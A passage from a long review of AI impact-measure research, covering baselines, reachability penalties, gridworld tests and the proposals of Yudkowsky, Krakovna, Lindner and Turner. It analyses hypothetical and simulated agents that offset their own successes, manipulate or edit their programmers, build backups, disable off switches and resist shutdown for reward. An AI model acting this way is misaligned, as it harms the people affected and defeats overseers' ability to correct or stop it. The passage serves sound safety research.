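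Yudkowsky (2015), in *Safe impact measure*, gave a reason for this hope. An AI's total effect is an upper limit on its effect on the things people care about, so an AI that keeps the total small doesn't need to know which things those are. He also imagined aliens with very different minds working on the same problem, and found it easy to believe that people would consider the aliens' solution safe. But he required that the measure leave no way to destroy a lot of value at a low score, ideally even for an AI with perfect control of every particle in the universe, and that it not raise so many false alarms that no plan passes.

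### An ideal distance between outcomes

An AI can't minimise the number of things it affects, because every action affects everything to some degree. Yudkowsky calculated that a one-gram weight on Earth accelerates the Moon by roughly 4 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared. If all such effects count, every plan gets the maximum penalty, so the penalty no longer influences the AI's choice. Designers might not notice this during training, when the AI's model of the world is crude and most things in it seem unconnected. A more capable version would recognise the connections, and the penalty would then stop restraining it, perhaps when it was already too intelligent for anyone to shut down.

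Yudkowsky therefore assumed a distance that works in whatever terms the AI describes the world, from chess moves to atoms or quantum fields, and that grows with the amount of change. If π₀ is the policy of doing nothing and π is the AI's actual plan, the penalty is proportional to

E[ distance between (outcome | π₀) and (outcome | π) ]

where E means the average over possible outcomes. The baseline is the world in which the programmers give the AI its task and it then does nothing.

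### Cancelling the effects of success

Suppose the programmers ask this AI to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. The cure would lower the number of deaths below the baseline. An AI that tracks the global death rate could then kill as many people as the cure saves to bring the rate back to its old level. It would keep the reward for the cure and reduce the penalty.

A more detailed measure doesn't prevent this. In the pump example, counting complaints street by street stopped the AI from moving them elsewhere. But suppose the cure saves 10 million people a year and the measure tracks individuals instead of totals. Killing 10 million other people would now double the deviation, because it would add 10 million unexpected deaths to 10 million unexpected survivals. The AI could keep the deviation smaller by curing the patients and then killing them on the days when cancer would have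 killed them.

Painting the cars has milder consequences. Owners see the new colour, gasp, ask what happened and perhaps have the car repainted, none of which happens in the baseline world. The AI can prevent these reactions by obscuring the owners' vision or by editing their brains so that they don't notice the colour. A brain edit is itself a change, but it may be much smaller than the changes it prevents. If an owner's reactions would add 50 units to the distance and the edit adds 2, the edit reduces the distance by a net 48. The formula doesn't penalise a change inside someone's head more than an equally large change to a garage door. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) lists such edits, along with freezing everything within reach, among the behaviours that a definition of low impact must exclude.

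Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, found a similar problem in Armstrong and Levinstein's method. They considered comparing the two forecasts by the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one forecast into the other. This distance can count a billion tiny shifts as much less than a billion large ones, so it may separate a harmless task from a conquest better than the maximum or the sum. But an AI that builds a house under this penalty still has a reason to keep the operator out of it, because living there could affect the operator's career and the local economy for years.

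Taylor and colleagues also imagined an AI that uses all its resources to stop bystanders from noticing it as it does its daily tasks. They hoped it would help to have the AI do its task and limit its footprint fairly well, then stop trying. They called this "mild optimisation", but nobody had a satisfactory definition of it. They pointed out that an AI that accepts any good enough plan may still choose an extreme one if it happens to consider that plan first.

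### Keeping people and surroundings on the predicted course

Yudkowsky's most troubling case is an AI that edits its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if it had received its task and then done nothing. If the AI did nothing, they would probably look for a fault, change some code and try again. If it finishes the task, they may instead celebrate, publish the result and think of another task for it, all of which increases the distance from the baseline world. The AI would therefore prefer them to keep looking for a fault even after it has finished the task.

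This is a stasis incentive, a reason to control people or surroundings so that they follow the course the baseline predicts. It goes beyond hiding a success, because even if the programmers know about the finished task, understand it and approve of it, their new decisions will still count as deviation from the baseline.

Yudkowsky also described an AI that spreads across galaxies to hold everything outside human bodies as close as possible to the state expected under inaction. This follows from the formula, which averages the distance between two actual outcomes. Suppose the temperature in a town on some day next year follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and anything the AI does disturbs the air enough to make the temperatures in the two worlds independent. The expected difference between the two worlds is then about 5.6 degrees if the AI leaves the weather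 alone, but about 4.0 degrees if it holds the temperature at the forecast average. Armstrong's method of comparing separate forecasts removes this reason to control the weather, but not the reason to control the programmers, because their forecast behaviour depends on whether the AI does its task.

An AI with several tasks ahead of it has another reason to control the weather. In Arbital's example, the nanomachines that paint the cars also quietly set up a weather-control system. This doesn't reduce the disturbance from the first task. But when the AI receives its next task, the system is already running and would keep running if the AI did nothing, so it is part of the new baseline. The AI's later actions then disturb the weather less, so their penalties are smaller.

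### Two agents that each count as harmless

A penalty can also fail when the agent doesn't try to restore or control anything. Suppose two AIs receive the same task and normally share the work, but either will take over all of it if the other stops. Each correctly predicts that if it did nothing, the other would do both shares with almost the same result, so each has a deviation near zero. Even if the pair moves the world 1,000 units from where it would be without either of them, neither is penalized for that change.

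Yudkowsky credited Armstrong with first noticing this problem. In Armstrong's plan for aiming a laser at an asteroid, each of two AIs falsely assumed that the other was off. The two backups here, by contrast, have accurate forecasts, and their penalties are low because each baseline removes only one of them.

The backup could also be people trying again. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledged in a footnote that people would probably do this if the AI failed to switch on. The baseline world would then soon contain the same AI doing the same things, so almost nothing the original AI did would count as impact. They thought an existing proposal of Armstrong's might be adapted to make the AI ignore those later attempts, but did not work out the details.

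An AI might even build its own backup. This needn't count as an extra effect during the first task, because the AI and its backup together take the same steps the AI would have taken alone. By the second task, the backup is part of the baseline, and both agents count as harmless. The designers could try to prevent this by penalising the AI, when it builds the backup, for the effect on later tasks. But the AI would then be minimising its impact across tasks, which gives it a reason to stabilise the weather in advance or influence what its programmers ask for.

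### Influencing the choice of tasks and exemptions

An AI that plans over several tasks will prefer the ones with low penalties. Suppose curing a disease and cataloguing a library are each worth 100 points, but the cure carries a penalty of 60 and the catalogue a penalty of 5. The AI scores 55 more points if the programmers choose the catalogue, and it could sway them by exaggerating the dangers of the cure. An honest warning about those dangers would also influence the programmers, and later researchers have had great difficulty telling the two kinds of influence apart.

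The programmers might instead keep the cure as the task and exempt some of its consequences from the penalty. Every exemption raises the AI's score, so the AI has a reason to seek exemptions. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that had no preference for exemptions and didn't look for consequences its programmers would exempt by mistake. Such mistakes may be harder to prevent, because the AI can exploit them without lying to or pressuring anyone. It can choose, from thousands of possible plans, one whose dangerous consequence resembles something the programmers usually approve.

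### The dilemma over allowed consequences

Some exemptions from the penalty seem unavoidable, because people usually set a task for its consequences. If those consequences add to the penalty, the AI has a reason to prevent them, and the problem is worse when the task is important. Suppose people use a low-impact AI to reduce the chance that some other AI destroys humanity and everything within its reach. Success would change the future of many galaxies, so the AI would have a reason to do the job in a way that probably wouldn't work. It might also offset its success by setting up devices that generate dangerous AIs at random.

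If the designers exempted every consequence of completing the task, they would exempt harmful ones too. For example, if the AI paints the cars with self-replicating pink nanomachines, the spread of those machines is a consequence of painting the cars. To let owners notice the colour but stop the machines from consuming the biosphere, the designers would have to say which consequences are good, and impact measures were meant to make that unnecessary.

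Taylor and colleagues suggested a narrower exemption that would use the AI's causal model of the world to identify effects causally downstream of the goal itself. If the goal is a finished house, a family moving in is downstream of it, but tearing down the neighbours' houses for materials is not. If the goal is only that the cars are pink, the exemption probably doesn't cover the pink nanomachines either, because a car can be pink without anything replicating.

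In the pump example, this exemption would replace the forecast for a noisy pump with one for a quiet pump, lowering the baseline from 60 complaints to 20. The honest repair would then have no penalty, while persuading residents to keep complaining would add a 40-point penalty. The AI would no longer have a reason to undo its success, but it would still have a reason to keep complaints close to the new forecast. If an unforeseen burst pipe caused 30 extra complaints, the AI would gain up to 30 points by discouraging them.

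Taylor and colleagues admitted that downstream effects do not correspond perfectly to intended ones. If a house the AI built collapses years later because of its poor design, the measure does not penalize the collapse, because it is downstream of the house. The measure does penalize the cost of materials, which is not downstream, even though everyone accepts the expense. They wanted the AI to ask its operator about such cases. For an AI whose task is to give advice, exempting downstream effects leaves the same gap as Armstrong's exempt output channel, because everything that people do in response to the advice is downstream of it.

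Programmers could also use the task reward to identify the effects that belong to the task. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) points out that some offsetting is desirable, such as closing a door that the agent opened earlier. Offsetting is undesirable when it undoes the task. In the simulations of *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), an agent earned its reward for removing a vase from a conveyor belt and then put the vase back. The 2020 paper suggests permitting offsetting in general and using the task reward to discourage the undesirable kind. For example, programmers would reward the survival of cancer patients as well as the cure. Lindner and colleagues warned that a reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough to make the agent ignore side effects.

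### Comparing a plan with typical ways of doing the task

Yudkowsky tentatively suggested looking at what usually follows from doing a task. Most ways of painting a car pink lead to the owner seeing that it is pink, so the AI could treat this as an allowed consequence. Few of them release self-replicating machines, so the AI could treat the spread of such machines as additional impact. Neither step explicitly requires a judgement about what is good. The table applies this suggestion and the two simpler rules to some of the consequences he discussed.

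| Consequence | What people want | Penalize all consequences | Exempt all results of success | Penalize unusually large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners are startled by their pink cars | Allow | Penalty | No penalty | No penalty |
| A cancer cure raises the population | Allow | Penalty | No penalty | No penalty |
| Pink nanomachines consume bystanders | Prevent | Penalty | No penalty | Penalty if few plans use such machines |
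| Shutting down a nuclear plant releases radioactivity | Prevent | Penalty | No penalty | Penalty only for more than the usual release |

The last column looks best, but its results depend on how the designers count ways of doing a task. Suppose the AI has 990 plans that use ordinary paint and 10 that use nanomachines, so 1% of the plans use nanomachines. If the nanomachines in each of those 10 plans could run any of a million slightly different programs, and the designers count each version as a separate plan, then 99.99% of the plans use nanomachines. Replicating paint now counts as typical, although it is just as dangerous as before.

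Taylor and colleagues described a similar difficulty with quantilizers, AIs that choose at random from, say, the top 1% of their possible actions. The designers have to find a way to weight the actions so that a random choice from all of them is safe and a random choice from the top 1% still does the task, which is hard. One option is to favour methods that people have already used. Yudkowsky discussed a related idea, an AI that makes plans similar to those its users have approved. This might work well for painting cars, but there is no established way to cure all cancers, and people would most want a capable AI for tasks that nobody has managed before.

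Even if the designers agreed on how to count plans, the typical result might not be what people want. An AI that shuts down a nuclear plant should release as little radioactivity as possible, and Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would want it to aim for the usual amount. A rule that penalizes every departure from the typical result would penalize an unusually clean shutdown. If the rule penalizes only larger effects, as in the table, the AI can release the usual amount without penalty. Yudkowsky thought it might still be possible to classify such cases without relying on human values, but he did not have a rule for doing so.

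### Using the measure to decide what to ask operators

Even if no rule can separate good consequences from bad ones, an impact measure could help people tell them apart. Under Yudkowsky's fallback, the AI would list all of a plan's large effects in order of size and show the list to its operators. They might approve a few, such as cured patients feeling healthier and a larger population using more resources. The AI would then minimise all other effects. For this to work, the measure would have to identify every effect that people would consider large.

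This would deal with the cancer case if the operators remembered to approve the fall in deaths, but the AI would still have a reason to influence what they approve. If it expected them to reject a large effect, it could also look for a plan that replaced that effect with many small ones, each too far down the list for anyone to read.

### Defining impact or learning it from people

In the comments on *Low impact*, Christiano questioned whether designers needed an explicit impact measure. He called Yudkowsky's alternative, training an AI on a list of bad effects, a straw man. He argued that a more realistic AI would learn to predict human judgements and avoid any change it expected a person to call problematic. While it was still bad at predicting, it would be unsure about many changes and could treat them all with caution.

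Christiano argued that such an AI should do at least as well as one with a separate impact measure. Suppose it can learn which changes are big but not which are important, and 1% of big changes are important. It can then assign every big change a 1% chance of being important, and avoid or report big changes accordingly. It would therefore already have anything useful in the concept of impact. He added that learning had a better track record than rules designed by hand and was easier to combine with existing systems. He still doubted that low impact had a clean definition.

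Yudkowsky replied that he had never assumed a fixed list of bad effects. He worried that training an AI to recognise everything it should avoid would fail, especially once the AI gained new abilities. A neural network can classify ordinary pictures correctly and still mistake a particular pattern of static for an object. A learned idea of impact might fail in the same way, and an AI searching for plans with a low predicted impact would be likely to find plans whose impact it underestimates. He thought that if low impact has a simple core, designers who understood it would know better what the AI had learned and where it might go wrong.

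He also doubted that people could check enough of the AI's warnings. He imagined a team of ten who could each do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day. If the AI ranked a catastrophic action as only the thousandth most suspicious item, the team would never reach it. By Christiano's own figure, if a plan involves 1,000 big changes and 1% of them are important, 10 need attention. With 400 quick checks, the team would find 4 of those 10 on average if the AI had no better way to rank the changes. This is a strong objection to learning only the size of changes, but it applies equally to Yudkowsky's fallback, which ranks effects by size.

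Christiano seems to have the better answer to the dilemma over allowed consequences. A system trained on human judgements could learn that people don't mind noticing a pink car but do mind being eaten by the paint, even if nobody finds a general rule that separates the two. Yudkowsky's worry is stronger when the AI is searching for loopholes. Christiano thought the main test would be the move from a weak AI with simple plans to a smarter one with cleverer plans, and recognised that the smarter AI might use some of its cleverness to appear to have a low impact. An AI that avoids only the changes it expects people to call problematic has a reason to choose changes they won't understand, or to change their opinions first.

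The two approaches can also be combined. Christiano, commenting on Yudkowsky's list of open problems, said he might accept direct work on particular concepts after researchers had turned the whole problem into one of learning and seen which parts were hardest. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind suggested on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an AI could learn about low impact from human preferences but keep it as a separate part of its reward, which might make the reward easier for people to interpret. She said she was not very certain about this.

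## Testing which baseline causes which misbehaviour, 2016 to 2021

The simplest impact measure penalizes an agent for the distance between the current state of the world and its state when the agent started. Amodei and colleagues warned in 2016 that this distance can depend heavily on how the designers describe the world. In their example, a spinning fan stays the same if the description records only whether it is on, but changes constantly if the description records the angle of its blades. In the second case, the agent can reduce its penalty by jamming the blades at their original angle.

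Such an agent would resist every source of change, including nature and other people. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered comparing the agent's future with one in which it acts very passively, for example by standing still. But a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it, so stopping is not always passive. They suggested that designers could instead start from a policy they know is safe, even if it does the task poorly, and improve it.

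The agent jams the fan partly because the description is so detailed and partly because it compares the blades with their position at a past moment. If it compared them with where they would be anyway, it would have no reason to jam them, however detailed the description. Krakovna and four colleagues at DeepMind separated these two causes systematically in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018, revised 2019). They treated the baseline and the deviation measure as independent choices, and tried combinations of them in small simulated worlds to see which choice caused which misbehaviour.

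### Three baselines

Suppose a gardening robot has worked for ten days. The starting-state baseline is the garden as it was on the first morning. The inaction baseline is the garden as it would be now if the robot had done nothing for all ten days. The stepwise inaction baseline is the garden as it would be now if the robot had worked for nine days and done nothing on the tenth.

If sₜ is the actual state after t steps, the baseline state b is s₀ for the starting-state baseline, sₜ⁽⁰⁾ for the inaction baseline and sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ for the stepwise inaction baseline. The number in brackets is the step at which the imagined world branches off from the actual one. Alexander Turner and colleagues had introduced the stepwise baseline along with attainable utility, which measures deviation using how much of various rewards the agent could obtain.

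On its own, the stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, so the penalty for that action is small. By the time the vase falls off the end and breaks, the baseline already includes the vase being on the belt, so the agent is not penalised for the breakage.

Designers can fill this gap with inaction rollouts, which are forecasts of what follows from a given state if the agent does nothing from then on. The agent makes one forecast from the actual state and another from the baseline state, and compares them. Turner and colleagues compared the two forecasts at a single later step, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues compared them at every later step and gave distant steps less weight. For the simpler of their two reachability measures, the penalty becomes

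(1 − γ) × (d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + …)

where dₖ is the deviation between the forecasts k steps ahead and γ is a number just below 1. If γ is 0.9 and the vase will break in two steps, so that the deviation is 0 twice and 1 from then on, the agent pays 0.81 at the moment it puts the vase on the belt.

### Two ways to measure deviation

Both of the paper's own deviation measures depend on how easily the agent can get from one state to another. The reachability of state y from state x is

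R(x; y) = the average of γᴺ under the best policy for getting there

where N is the number of steps the journey takes. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already in y and 0 if it can never get there. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. Setting γ to 1 removes this discount for time, so that reachability becomes the probability of ever arriving.

The first measure is unreachability, which asks how hard it would be to get from the actual state s to the baseline state b:

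unreachability = 1 − R(s; b)

This measure takes its maximum value of 1 after any irreversible action, so an agent receives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

The second measure, relative reachability, counts how many states have become harder to reach than they would be from the baseline:

relative reachability = the average, over all states x, of max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

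Krakovna and colleagues illustrated relative reachability with a room that contains two vases. Each vase can be intact or broken, so the room has four possible states. An agent that does nothing can still reach all four. If it breaks one vase, it can reach only two, and the deviation without discounting is 1/2. If it breaks both, it can reach only one, and the deviation rises to 3/4. Unreachability is 1 whether the agent breaks one vase or both.

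Relative reachability can tell a large disruption from a small one, but its sensitivity fades quickly as the damage grows. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking the first adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125. The penalty for breaking all hundred is less than twice the penalty for breaking one, and the last ninety together add less than 0.001. The paper proposed giving more weight to states that people value, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. That could correct the problem, but it would make the measure openly dependent on human values.

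The formula above is truncated, meaning it counts losses of reachability but ignores gains. Krakovna and colleagues also tried an absolute version that counts both.

### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues ran the experiments in gridworlds, which are simulated rooms made of squares. They used tabular Q-learning, in which the agent learns by trial and error and keeps a table of the reward it expects from each action in each state. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, with no random exploration in the last 1,000. They tested all three baselines with unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. They tried discounted and undiscounted, truncated and absolute versions, but left out undiscounted attainable utility because it failed to converge. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

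A performance score, hidden from the agent, measured whether it did the task safely. After rescaling, 1 stands for the desired behaviour and 0 for the misbehaviour under test. For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score, so a score of 0 means that none of the eight weights worked. Choosing weights this way also made the good scores depend on information that designers would not normally have, since a designer who could already score safety would hardly need an impact penalty.

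In the sushi test, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it at the end of the belt. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and can get there equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. With no penalty, the agent scored 0.8, leaving the dish alone most of the time. With the starting-state baseline and relative reachability, it scored 0. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it, and this baseline penalises the agent for that loss, so the agent took the dish off the belt. This is interference, in which an agent stops changes that other people or natural processes would have caused. With either inaction baseline, the person eats the sushi in the baseline world too, and the agent scored close to 1 with every penalty.

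Unreachability didn't cause interference even with the starting-state baseline, but this is weak evidence in its favour. The agent cannot return to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always 1. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary by the DeepMind researchers, notes that this has the same effect as a fixed penalty for every move. Krakovna later said on AXRP that the result was an artefact of the gridworld. In a world where saving the sushi would make the starting state reachable again, unreachability would presumably encourage interference too.

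In the vase test, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98. The starting-state baseline worked well because the vase is intact at the start. With the inaction baseline, the discounted versions of unreachability and relative reachability scored 0 because the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and put the vase back. The undiscounted, truncated versions avoided this because they don't penalize reversible actions such as taking the vase off. Every penalty did well with the stepwise baseline.

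The box test exposes a fault in unreachability as a deviation measure. A box blocks the way to the goal, and the shortest route pushes it into a corner, where it stays stuck. A slightly longer route pushes it to one side, where the agent can still move it. Either way, the agent ends up on the far side of the box and can't restore the original arrangement, so unreachability is 1 for both routes. Agents penalised for unreachability scored 0 with every baseline, the same as agents with no penalty. Those penalised using relative reachability scored close to 1 with every baseline, because a box in a corner makes many more states unreachable.

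The last test gives the agent an off switch that will end the episode before it reaches the goal, unless it disables the switch first. With the starting-state baseline, the agent left the switch alone, probably because disabling it is irreversible. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch under truncated relative reachability but not under the absolute version, probably because an agent that stays on can reach more states than one that is shut off, and the truncated version ignores gains in reachability. Counting gains protects the switch but also discourages improvements that people want.

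| Test | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Relative reachability takes the meal away; unreachability does not | No interference | No interference |
| Vase | Vase stays safe | Both measures put the vase back if discounted | Vase stays safe |
| Box | Unreachability traps the box; relative reachability does not | Same | Same |
| Off switch | Switch left alone | Truncated relative reachability disables the switch | Not tested |

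Attainable utility behaved much like relative reachability in all four tests. The stepwise baseline has no result for the off switch test because the program for its rollouts assumed a world without randomness, which this test includes. Even so, the experiments support the paper's main claim fairly well. Whether the agent interfered or put the vase back depended mainly on the baseline, while whether it trapped the box depended only on the deviation measure.

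### Why putting the vase back pays

The inaction baseline rewards offsetting because the vase breaks in the baseline world, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every step it stays intact. Suppose the agent earns 50 points for rescuing the vase, then loses 2 points at each of the 18 remaining steps if the vase is intact. An agent that keeps the vase safe scores 50 − 36 = 14, while one that puts it back after one step scores 50 − 2 = 48.

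No positive weight removes this incentive. If the penalty for an intact vase is p points per step, rescuing the vase and keeping it safe scores 50 − 18p, while rescuing it and then letting it break scores 50 − p, which is higher for any p above zero. Once p exceeds about 2.8, keeping the vase safe scores less than doing nothing, but at that weight rescuing it and then letting it break still scores about 47.

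With the stepwise baseline, the agent loses points once for each change. Taking the vase off the belt reduces its score by 2 points to 48. From then on an intact vase is the default, so putting it back on the belt is a new deviation and reduces the score by another 2 points to 46. The agent now scores higher by leaving the vase off the belt.

Krakovna came to think that the task reward was also at fault, because it rewarded the agent for removing the vase from the belt but not for the vase being intact afterwards. She said on AXRP that in the first version of this test, the agent repeatedly put the vase back and removed it again to collect more reward. She stopped this with what she called a hack, arranging the belt so that the agent could never catch up with a vase it had put back. The test shows that the inaction baseline can give an agent a reason to undo its work, but a better task reward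 would have removed that reason in this case.

### What the stepwise baseline gives up

The stepwise baseline works only if doing nothing for a moment is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car, the forecasts with and without the spill both end in a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for the spill. The baseline could instead be a car that follows the road, but someone would have to define that default for each task.

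Lindner and colleagues added that the ordinary inaction baseline has the same fault if the agent takes over a car that is already moving. They also described an error in the opposite direction. When the agent considers jumping, the rollout simulates it doing nothing after leaving the ground, so the penalty includes a bad landing that the agent would actually avoid. They proposed basing the forecast on the agent's actual policy, which would remove this error. However, the penalty would then be only as reliable as the agent's account of its own intentions.

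*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna et al., 2020) gives the more damaging example. An agent must open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the rollout assumes that it does nothing afterwards and so never closes the door. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by preventing it.

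Suppose the shopping is worth 50 points, the penalty for a broken vase is 10 points, and the agent loses 1 point for the time it takes to close the door. With the stepwise baseline, the agent scores 40 if it leaves the door open and 39 if it closes it. Krakovna pointed out on AXRP that this baseline may even penalise the agent further for closing the door, because that changes what would happen by default. With the inaction baseline, the agent scores 40 if it leaves the door open and 49 if it closes it, because the vase is intact in a world where the agent never left.

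Closing the door is offsetting, like putting the rescued vase back on the belt. The inaction baseline encourages both and the stepwise baseline discourages both, although people want the agent only to close the door. Flo, who summarised Krakovna's analysis for the Alignment Newsletter, described this as a trade-off between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding incentives to offset. Krakovna thought in 2019 that the stepwise baseline was clearly better, but changed her mind because of the door example.

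### The future-task proposal

The 2020 paper tried to base a penalty on a reason side effects matter. A broken vase, for example, matters because somebody may later want to put flowers in it. The agent therefore considers both its current task and an unknown future task, which will start from whatever state the agent leaves behind. In the paper's version, the future task is to reach a particular state, and every state is equally likely to be the goal. The faster the agent could reach each possible goal, the more extra reward it earns.

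In this simple form, the proposal encourages interference. If a person eats the sushi, the agent can no longer carry out any future task that involves it, so the agent takes the sushi away. Krakovna and her co-authors define interference exactly. They set the task reward to zero, so that the agent has nothing to do, and say it has an interference incentive if some policy earns more extra reward than the baseline policy of doing nothing.

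Their smallest example has two states. The world starts in state 0 and moves permanently to state 1 unless the agent prevents it. Staying in state 0 keeps both states available as future goals. With γ = 0.99, preventing the move earns the agent more reward unless state 1 is at least 100 times as likely as state 0 to be the next goal. If the designer treats all future tasks as equally likely, the agent will therefore prevent the move.

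The remedy is to imagine a second agent that does nothing during the current task and then attempts the same future task. The real agent earns the extra reward for a future task only when both have reached the goal, so it has to wait if it gets there first. The reward for a goal becomes the average of γ raised to the power max(N, N′), where N and N′ are the numbers of steps the real and the imagined agent need. Saving the sushi no longer helps, because the imagined agent lets the person eat it and can then never complete a task that requires it.

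The paper proves that, in a world without randomness, this version creates no interference incentive and gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability. The proposal uses the ordinary inaction baseline, in which the imagined agent does nothing from the start, so the real agent has a reason to close the door.

In gridworld tests, an agent with the simple version took the sushi once per episode, and an agent with the imagined companion never did. Neither caused side effects in three further tests with a vase or boxes in the way. These agents calculated the reward exactly, which took too much memory in the largest test. When a neural network estimated the reward instead, adding the companion reduced the average number of interferences per episode from 0.64 to 0.05. The network-based agents still caused about one side effect per episode in the largest test, compared with three for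 an agent with no extra reward. None of these tests involved a rescued vase or an open door, so they do not show whether the method handles offsetting.

Randomness is a harder problem. Suppose a person enters the room one time in ten and knocks over a vase. The agent should neither stop the person when this happens nor break the vase when it doesn't. The paper concludes that the agent has to compare its effects with what would have happened in that particular case, not with an average over all possible cases. Designers can arrange this in a simulation by reusing the same random numbers in both worlds, but according to the paper it is unclear how anyone could do it outside a simulation.

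### Objections from Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans

The future-task proposal also brings back the incentive to return the rescued vase, and the 2020 paper relies on the task reward to outweigh it. If an intact vase earns 5 points per step and the penalty is 2 points per step, the agent gains 3 points for each step it leaves the vase safe.

Besides warning that such a reward might outweigh the penalty for real side effects, Lindner and colleagues raised two other objections in 2021. First, many tasks have no end point. An agent that manages a warehouse collects rewards as it works, so the designers have no finished state to reward. Second, the agent now has a reason to resist being shut down, which is a worse problem than a side effect such as a broken vase. At 3 points per step, an agent that prevents its operators from switching it off for 100 more steps gains 300 points.

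They concluded that offsetting remained unsolved and that the field needed a new baseline that would let an agent close the door but not put the vase back on the belt. They proposed using a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what, to distinguish the two actions. If the task is to reach a goal state, the task's consequences are whatever that state causes. The agent should leave those alone and may undo anything else. When the goal is to have the vase off the belt, the vase's survival is a consequence of the goal, so the agent must not reverse it. The open door is only a step towards the goal of being at the shop, so the agent may close it.

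The rule sorts these two examples correctly. It resembles the exemption for downstream effects that Taylor and colleagues suggested in 2016, but it restricts what the agent may undo, whereas theirs determined which effects were penalised. Lindner and colleagues noted that the rule needs a causal graph of the agent's surroundings and works only for tasks with a definite goal state. They left open how to handle other tasks.

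The causal rule itself also has difficulty with a test case that Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, had written. In it, an agent sets up a nuclear power plant that causes some pollution, which people would want the agent to clean up. If the goal state is a running plant, the goal causes the pollution, just as the goal in the vase example causes the vase to survive, so the rule would tell the agent to leave the pollution alone. To separate the two cases, somebody has to specify that pollution is bad and an intact vase is good, because a causal graph doesn't contain that information.

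No choice of baseline would correct the AI's behaviour in Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant example. The AI prefers the toxic reaction whether it compares the plant with one that never ran or with one that paused a moment ago. They added that if the AI found a free way to capture carbon dioxide while running the plant, a penalty on all change would discourage that too. Measures like relative reachability and attainable utility can include weights for what people value, but designers would have to choose those weights for every situation the agent might meet.

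Lindner and colleagues also discussed butterfly effects. With either inaction baseline, just moving around can make every plan look very different from the baseline, and the problem gets worse as the agent gets better at prediction. Like Armstrong and Levinstein before them, they recommended comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two particular histories.

This recommendation conflicts with the approach the 2020 paper favours for a random world, and neither paper resolves the conflict. In the 2020 paper's example, the vase has a one in ten chance of breaking without the agent. An agent that always keeps the person out of the room, and then breaks the vase itself one time in ten, leaves that probability unchanged. A measure that compares probabilities would miss this unless it also tracked who entered the room. Comparing particular histories would catch it, but would also penalise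 the agent for every change in the weather.

### Whether later work has settled the choice

Krakovna said on AXRP in 2021 that the choice of baseline was still very much open, and that there might be no elegant answer. She also thought the ordinary inaction baseline seems less relevant the longer an agent has been working, because the world in which it never acted grows less like the present one. She wondered whether designers could reset the baseline whenever the agent finishes part of its task, but thought this ad hoc.

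A reset would protect the rescued vase, because the rescue would become part of the new baseline. Whether the agent closes the door depends on when the designers reset the baseline. If they count leaving the house as a completed part of the task, the baseline resets with the door open and the agent has no reason to close it. If they reset only after the shopping, the agent closes the door first.

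Naiff and Goel reviewed the same three baselines in 2023 and found problems with all of them. They suggested a compromise in which the agent plans a fixed number of steps at a time and compares the plan with doing nothing for that period. The agent would have a reason to close the door within the period, but no reason to reverse things it did long ago. They considered late reversals the most dangerous, because people may have made decisions that rely on the change. If an agent built a road years ago and families have since settled along it, tearing up the road does far more harm than never having built it. The compromise still permits some unwanted offsetting within each period, such as putting back a vase the agent has just rescued, and it misses any harm that appears after the period ends.

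Practice has changed little. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline for its penalty on negative side effects, for the familiar reasons that this baseline doesn't penalise one action repeatedly and doesn't penalise inaction. Those reasons are sound, but the door example had shown the drawback of this baseline five years earlier.

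The most recent work uses the world without the agent for a different purpose. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent as the line between beneficial and harmful results. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below this line without causing a catastrophe. The paper defines a result as more catastrophic the closer its value comes to that of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with what people want.

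This definition compares how good two worlds are for people rather than how different they look, so it does not treat a cure for cancer as a deviation to cancel. But it judges an agent's results by the designer's true preferences, which an impact penalty was meant to do without. Researchers can use it as a standard for analysing catastrophes, but it does not settle which baseline to put in an agent's reward.

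## Penalising changes in what the agent could achieve, 2018 to 2026

By 2018 Alexander Turner, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, had concluded that any penalty on effects in the world gives the agent one of two bad incentives. If the penalty covers everything that changes, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing things, and if it leaves out what other people do, the agent has a reason to get them to make the changes it would be penalised for making itself. In *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), Turner proposed measuring changes in what the agent can achieve instead of its effects on the world.

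He started from the idea that people call an event bad when it reduces their ability to achieve their goals. He then dropped the value judgement and defined impact as any change in the ability to achieve goals. Making one paperclip or painting a few cars pink therefore has a low impact, because the AI can still do almost everything it could do before. That is no longer true if it turns the planet into paperclips or fills the universe with pink cars, so those actions have a high impact.

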